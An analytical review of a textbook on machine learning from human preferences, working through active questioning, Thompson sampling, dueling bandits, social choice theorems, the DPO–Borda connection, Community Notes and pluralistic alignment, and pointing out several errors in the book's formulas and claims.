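Schacht and colleagues offer better evidence that choosing questions helps. They personalised an image generator by having GPT-4.1-mini stand in for a human user and choose among four images at a time. With their chosen questions, the fitted model correctly predicted about 60% of new choices, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy stayed near 60% with less training data, while accuracy with random questions fell. However, they did not report an 80% saving or test the method with people. Well-chosen questions should save some effort, but how much will depend on the pool, and efficient questioning can also neglect some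 groups of people.

### From a best guess to a posterior

A system that has to act needs an estimate of how wrong its best guess could be. Bayesians describe this uncertainty with a posterior, which combines a prior belief with the likelihood of the data. The posterior has no convenient formula for yes/no answers, so the book uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. If a user's taste is a single number with a standard normal prior, the curvature is 1 plus the sum of p(1 − p) × v² over past answers, where p is the predicted probability of a yes and v is the item's feature. The variance is 1 divided by this curvature, so the Fisher information used to choose questions also determines how uncertain the system should be.

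For nonlinear preferences, such as a preference for medium-length answers, the book uses a Gaussian process, a prior over utility functions with a kernel that makes similar items likely to have similar utilities. The Gaussian process can also help choose which questions to ask. In the slides, a question's score is how unpredictable the answer is now, minus how unpredictable it would still be if the utilities were known. This favours questions that a person can answer clearly but whose answers the model can't yet predict.

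*Action* defines W as the curvature of the log-posterior, which includes the prior, but then mistakenly uses W in a variance formula that needs the curvature of the likelihood alone. For one item with a prior variance of 1 and an answer that carries 0.25 of information, the posterior variance should be 0.8. The printed formula gives 0.44, so a student who coded it literally would get an overconfident model.

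### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, the system draws one value at random from the posterior, acts as if that value were true, observes the response and updates the posterior. William Thompson proposed this method for clinical trials in 1933.

In the book's example, the posterior for a user's taste U is a normal distribution with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.5. Three items have features of 0.5, 1.0 and −0.3, and each item's utility is U times its feature.

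| Draw of U | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.60 | −0.48 | Item 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.70 | −0.21 | Item 2 |
| −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.03 | Item 3 |

The book calls the third draw rare, and it is rarer than the table suggests. The system never chooses item 1, and it chooses item 3 only when the draw is negative, which happens about 0.8% of the time, or once in 120 rounds. If the standard deviation were 1, the draw would be negative 11.5% of the time.

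The example is also an odd illustration of exploration, because it involves little conflict between learning and acting well. The item that looks best is the one whose response would be most informative. At the posterior mean, a response to item 2 carries about eight times as much Fisher information about U as a response to item 3.

The authors warn that Thompson sampling works only with an accurate posterior. If the standard deviation in the example were wrongly set at 0.25, item 3 would be chosen less than once in a million rounds, and exploration would effectively stop. They specifically caution against using a single point estimate, which is hard to reconcile with their later statement that online DPO is "essentially Thompson Sampling". Online DPO normally trains one policy, which is a point estimate. Its answers vary because a language model samples its words, not because anyone has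 drawn from a posterior over what people want.

As answers accumulate, the posterior narrows and the system tries fewer alternatives, so it may be slow to detect a change in the user's taste. The book suggests discounting old answers, using only recent ones, or testing for sudden changes.

### Dueling bandits and three kinds of winner

In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly picks an option and sees its reward. In a dueling bandit problem, it picks two options and learns only which one the person prefers. Regret is the total loss from not always offering the best option. Suppose the best option would beat one of the two offered 60% of the time and the other 70% of the time, which is 0.1 and 0.2 above an even chance. Weak regret for that round is 0.1, based on the better of the two, and strong regret is 0.2, based on the worse. With a good algorithm, the average regret per round falls towards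 zero.

One such algorithm, the Interleaved Filter, keeps a champion and compares it with every remaining option. It drops options that are worse with high confidence, and promotes a challenger that is better with high confidence. This assumes that the options have a consistent order from best to worst, but a group's preferences don't always have one. For example, A might beat B 80% of the time, while B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time.

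A Condorcet winner beats every other option head to head, and this example has none. The Borda rule always shows the option with the highest average win rate. That is A, with 60% against 50% for C and 40% for B, even though most people prefer C to A. The von Neumann winner is a lottery over the options that no single option beats more than half the time. Here it shows C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. The book rightly calls the choice of rule a normative decision, since it determines what counts as regret.

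*Action* describes the von Neumann winner inconsistently. Its summary gives the minimax lottery above, but its main text requires only a lottery that beats a randomly chosen option more than half the time. Always showing A would meet that weaker requirement, with a win rate of 57% if A against itself counts as half a win.

### Large spaces and active teachers

Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses only comparisons to look for the best option in a large or continuous space, such as all the settings of a walking exoskeleton. It usually models utility with a Gaussian process, then applies a rule to choose which options to compare next. One rule, qEUBO, picks the set whose best member has the highest expected utility, and under certain assumptions it converges on the best option. A similar rule, qEI, maximises expected improvement over the current best estimate, but it can get stuck and ask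 about the same pair forever. For another method, POP-BO, the book gives cumulative regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds of comparisons, compared with T^(1/2) when the system can measure utility directly. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 against 100. The book therefore recommends numerical ratings where people can give reliable ones.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also known as an assistance game, people can do more than answer questions. A human and a robot share the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human may do best by teaching, which can mean giving up some immediate reward to show the robot something useful. For example, a user might pick a more instructive answer over a slightly better one. This works only if the human is approximately rational and wants to teach. The book warns that people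 may be inattentive or unaware that anyone is interpreting their behaviour, and that the order of options, their wording and the default affect what people choose. If a user always picks the first answer on the screen, a system built on CIRL could mistake that habit for a preference.

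## Whose preferences count when behaviour misleads and people disagree

Mistaking a habit for a preference is an example of what Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, call an inversion problem. A developer wants to know a mental state, such as what someone wants or what an expert really thinks, but has data only on behaviour. More of the same data will improve predictions of what people do without showing what they want. The developer needs a model of how the mental state produces the behaviour to infer one from the other.

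### Snacks and tired doctors

Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and has settled on keeping a few small bags. The pantry records that the bags keep emptying, so it orders bigger ones, and the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to.

Truong, Haupt and Koyejo retell this story in *Aggregation* and add the example of doctors who prescribe differently as they tire. They cite no figures, but Kleinberg and colleagues point to research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers who automate medical judgements typically don't record how long the doctor had been working, so they can't correct for fatigue later.

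Annotators who compare chatbot answers get tired too. In one of the book's exercises, they choose at random in 30% of comparisons after their first hour. These random choices leave the better answers ahead, as the random label noise did in the simulated test. But suppose they pick the longer answer in those 30% instead. If attentive judges would choose the short answer about the carpet stain 60% of the time, it wins 42% of comparisons, and the reward model learns the wrong order.

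Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting careful judgements on a small sample, using them to learn how quick behaviour differs from considered preference, and correcting the larger dataset accordingly. For annotation, a developer could also repeat some early comparisons late in a session. This would help distinguish fatigue from indifference, because a tired judge will contradict themselves mainly near the end, while one who is indifferent between two answers will do so throughout.

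### What no voting rule can do

People would still disagree even if every label reflected a considered judgement. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings into a single group ranking without cycles. With at least three options and two voters, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- **Unanimity:** If everyone ranks A above B, the group does too.
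- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** The group's order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B. (This is a condition on rankings, unlike the IIA of choice models.)
- **Non-dictatorship:** No single voter's strict preferences always become the group's.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick one winner without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, every such rule except a dictatorship sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their ranking. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo shorten this in their summary to the claim that non-dictatorial rules are always manipulable. This is too broad, because a majority vote between two options gives nobody a reason to misreport.

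The Borda count illustrates both theorems. With four options, each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, then 2, 1 and 0 to the others. Suppose one annotator ranks four answers A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 8 points to 7. If the first annotator falsely reports A, C, D, B, then B drops to 6 points and A, the annotator's true first choice, wins. The winner changed from B to A although no voter changed their order of the two, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

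The textbook gets around Arrow's theorem by weakening independence to a condition called IIA′. Under IIA′, the winner may not switch between A and B if every voter keeps both the order of A and B and the number of options between them. The Borda count satisfies this condition because those two facts determine the difference between the scores of A and B. In the example, the first annotator put two options between A and B, so IIA′ permits the switch and doesn't prevent the annotator from lying.

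Restricting what people can prefer helps with both theorems. Suppose the only question is how long an answer should be, and preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has an ideal length and likes answers less the longer or shorter they are than that. If five people's ideals are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 sentences, the median is 5. The person who wants 9 can't raise the median by asking for 20, and asking for fewer than 5 would only lower it. A designer can also add fixed "phantom" votes. Two phantoms at 2 would move the median to 4, which favours shorter answers without giving anyone a reason to lie. This works only if one scale captures the disagreement, and chatbot answers can differ in length, accuracy and tone at once.

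Amartya Sen's liberal paradox of 1970 arises when people care about each other's choices. In the textbook's example, Prude reads a controversial book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd do so. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody do so. If each person decides whether to read it themselves, nobody reading ranks above Prude reading, and Lewd reading ranks above nobody reading. But both prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so the ranking is circular.

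### Testing the link between DPO and the Borda count

Developers who train on many people's comparisons are in effect using a voting rule. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo state a theorem that DPO raises each response's probability, relative to the reference policy, in proportion to its Borda score, which is its average win rate against responses drawn from that policy. The theorem gets the order of the responses right, but the changes in probability are not proportional to the Borda scores.

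Let s(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which measures how far training has raised response y. Suppose both responses in each pair come from one common distribution μ, the data are unlimited, and the policy can give each response any probability. If the loss has a finite minimum, its derivative with respect to s(y) is zero there, which gives

Σ μ(y′) σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = Σ μ(y′) P(y beats y′).

Both sums run over all responses y′, and comparing a response with itself counts as half a win. The right side is the Borda score of y. The left side is the same increasing function of s(y) for every response, because each response is compared with the same set. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher s(y), so DPO ranks the responses by Borda score.

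Proportionality fails even with two responses. If the first wins 80% of the time, then σ(s₁ − s₂) = 0.8, so s₁ − s₂ = log 4 and the ratio of their upweightings is 4^(1/β). With β = 0.1, that ratio is 4¹⁰, about a million, while the ratio of their win rates is only 4.

Setting β to 1 would make the claim true in that example, but not in general. In one of the book's exercises, the first response beats the second 70% of the time and the third 60% of the time, and the second beats the third 80% of the time. The first response's total win rate is 1.2 times the second's and 2.2 times the third's. At β = 1, DPO raises the first response's probability 1.3 times as much as the second's and 2.7 times as much as the third's. At β = 0.1, these factors are about 17 and 20,000.

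Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already proved the correct version for reward models, which is that Bradley-Terry scores fitted to uniformly sampled pairs rank options in Borda order. They claimed only that the order matches, and they credited similar results to a 2014 paper by Rajkumar and Agarwal. The bibliography of *Aggregation* lists neither paper.

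Truong, Haupt and Koyejo warn that their result may fail if developers oversample some types of response, if different groups of annotators judge different pairs, or if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The first two warnings are sound, because responses are no longer compared with the same alternatives or by the same annotators. But the Borda order holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, because the derivation works for any win rates. It holds in the exercise above, for example, where the win rates don't fit the model, under which the first response would beat the third about 90% of the time. A more practical limit is that a neural network can't adjust each response's score independently.

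Borda order can disadvantage minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, though skipping past it is only a minor inconvenience. If 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, the chatbot learns to leave it out, even if the other 20% of users need it to afford college. Comparisons record which answer a person preferred but not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when such differences between people are hidden, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone.

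One proposed reward model gives each response a distribution of scores, which is wide where judgements conflict. In a test on data that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, a standard reward model scored the unsafe response higher for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring each response by the low end of its distribution cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

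### Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers write and rate notes that add context to posts. The rating model behind this system, Community Notes, is designed to stop the largest camp from simply outvoting the others:

rating = overall mean + rater effect + note effect + viewpoint match + noise

The rater effect measures how generous a rater is. The viewpoint match is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The system selects a note only if its note effect passes a threshold.

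Suppose 90% of raters belong to a camp at position +1 and the rest to a camp at position −1. The first camp rates a partisan note 1 and the second rates it 0, while both rate another note 0.8. The partisan note has the higher plain average, 0.9 against 0.8. But if we ignore the overall mean and rater effects, the model fits the partisan note's ratings as 0.5 + 0.5 × position, so its note effect is 0.5, against 0.8 for the other note. The viewpoint match, 0.5 × position, accounts for the one-sided praise, so a note needs support from both camps to get a high note effect.

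The result depends on where the model places zero. If zero were the average rater's position instead of the midpoint between the camps, the partisan note's effect would be 0.9 again. Moving zero changes the note effects but not the predictions, so the ratings can't determine where zero belongs, and the fitting procedure has to set it. In *Whose?*, Truong, Haupt and Koyejo also warn that volunteer raters aren't representative and that the model may leave out some viewpoints entirely.

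### The peer-review assistant

Most of *Whose?* follows an imaginary AI assistant that learns from past peer reviews at a conference with 10,000 papers and 5,000 reviewers. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo use this example to argue that every technical choice is also a choice about whose preferences matter.

**Elicitation.** The designers might collect more data from people who write long reviews because they take length as a sign of expertise, but length also depends on how much time a reviewer has. In one exercise, 60% of both junior and senior reviewers have high expertise, but juniors are short of time 70% of the time and seniors only 10%. If being short of time has the same effect on review length in both groups, 58% of seniors and 34% of juniors write at least 500 words, so the designers would query seniors 1.7 times as often as juniors. A long review is almost equally good evidence of expertise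 in either group (87% for seniors, 85% for juniors). Interpreting short reviews the same way for both groups would be a bigger mistake, because 47% of juniors who write one are experts, compared with 23% of seniors.

The basic Bradley-Terry model ignores a reviewer's workload. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* suggests subtracting λn from the utility of each paper, where n is the number of papers the reviewer has already done. This could help predict whether someone will accept another paper, but not which of two papers they prefer, because the same λn is subtracted from both and cancels. For the same reason, it doesn't relax the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), contrary to the book's claim. The penalty would have to vary between papers, for example by being larger for difficult ones.

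If the reference policy comes from all past reviews, people who write more reviews influence it more. If seniors are 30% of reviewers and each writes three times as many reviews as a junior, they supply 56% of the data. Weighting reviewers equally removes this advantage but makes the estimates noisier.

*Machine Learning from Human Preferences* calls it liberal assistance when the assistant helps a harsh reviewer stay harsh, and illiberal assistance when it nudges the reviewer towards a community standard. In an exercise where negative numbers mean a harsh tone, 30% of reviewers prefer −0.8, 70% prefer 0.6, and the standard is 0.3. Moving everyone halfway to the standard cuts average harshness from 0.24 to 0.075, but it also makes the constructive reviewers less constructive. The book recommends normally following the user's preferences, but overriding them when this prevents harm to others,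 when the preferences formed under bad conditions such as fatigue, or when individual choices add up to collective harm. Users should know about any override and be able to appeal.

Biases at these stages can reinforce each other, as seniors get better help, use the assistant more and supply still more data. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives a worked example in which a 10% sampling bias can become a 40% performance gap after one feedback cycle. Elsewhere in the chapter, and in the slides *Whose Preferences?*, similar growth takes 15 rounds. Neither version cites an empirical source, so the figure is best read as an illustration. Neither matches the textbook's formula, under which a 10% advantage grows to 12% after one round and about 40% after seven, and seniors get help more than four times as good after 15.

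That formula assumes quality rises more than proportionally with data. Returns to data usually diminish, and in an exercise that assumes diminishing returns, the gap disappears after one round with the values given, then reverses in the juniors' favour. A gap could still widen if people who get poor help stop using the assistant, but designers would have to measure whether this happens.

As a remedy at the elicitation stage, Machine Learning from Human Preferences proposes stratified sampling, which guarantees each group a minimum number of questions and allows active learning within groups. This makes elicitation less efficient. If 30% of questions must go to a group whose answers split 90–10, and answers to the rest split evenly, designers need about 24% more questions to collect the same Fisher information. Quotas also protect only the groups that designers think to count. Ten yes-or-no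 attributes define 1,024 combinations, with about five reviewers in each at this conference.

### Giving groups a share of the answers

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the trained policy to reflect the size of each group. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, RLHF without a penalty for departing from the reference policy always produces the first. The penalty reduces this effect, but when its weight β is small, a modest majority still dominates the output. Kim and colleagues propose that the policy should produce each group's favourite response with a probability of at least some fraction of that group's share of the population. They also limit how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

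The simplest way to do this would be to pick a person at random and give their favourite response. Nobody would have a reason to lie, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this method out because it uses chance. But pairwise data don't show how many people favour each response. If half of people rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair ties and B is nobody's favourite. If half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every pair still ties, but B is the favourite of half. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the range of group sizes that fit the comparisons and build a policy from that range.

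With groups of 60% and 40%, proportional output gives people their own group's favourite only 52% of the time on average, compared with 60% if the system always gives the majority's favourite. A system that could tell the groups apart could do better than either approach.

### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to making preferences the target at all. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those things. They think an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For example, most users might tell developers, sincerely and accurately, that they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but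 that wouldn't settle whether the chatbot should write them.

Truong, Haupt and Koyejo answer part of this objection in the book. They separate behaviour from preference, tell designers to consider people who never use the system, and allow overrides to prevent harm. But the inversion problem is still about finding out what people really want, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even well-informed preferences can be unacceptable or the product of oppressive conditions. The textbook recommends consulting affected communities, but these chapters give no method for learning an agreed standard that compares with the methods for learning a utility.

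Negotiating standards doesn't end disagreement. If people rank three or more candidate standards, Arrow's theorem applies to those rankings too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on principles more easily than on a ranking of every outcome, and that groups can run separate systems when the effects on others are small.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that annotators already judge answers against criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than reporting what they would like as users. The mathematics of reward models can stay the same under this reading, but the annotators' authority changes. Representing people in proportion to their numbers makes sense if labels express taste. If labels are evidence about whether an answer is harmful, knowledge matters more, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from the people most directly affected.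 The method of Kim and colleagues doesn't distinguish between these cases. If 20% of annotators fail to recognise an antisemitic trope and prefer the answer that contains it, proportional representation would give that answer a share of the output.
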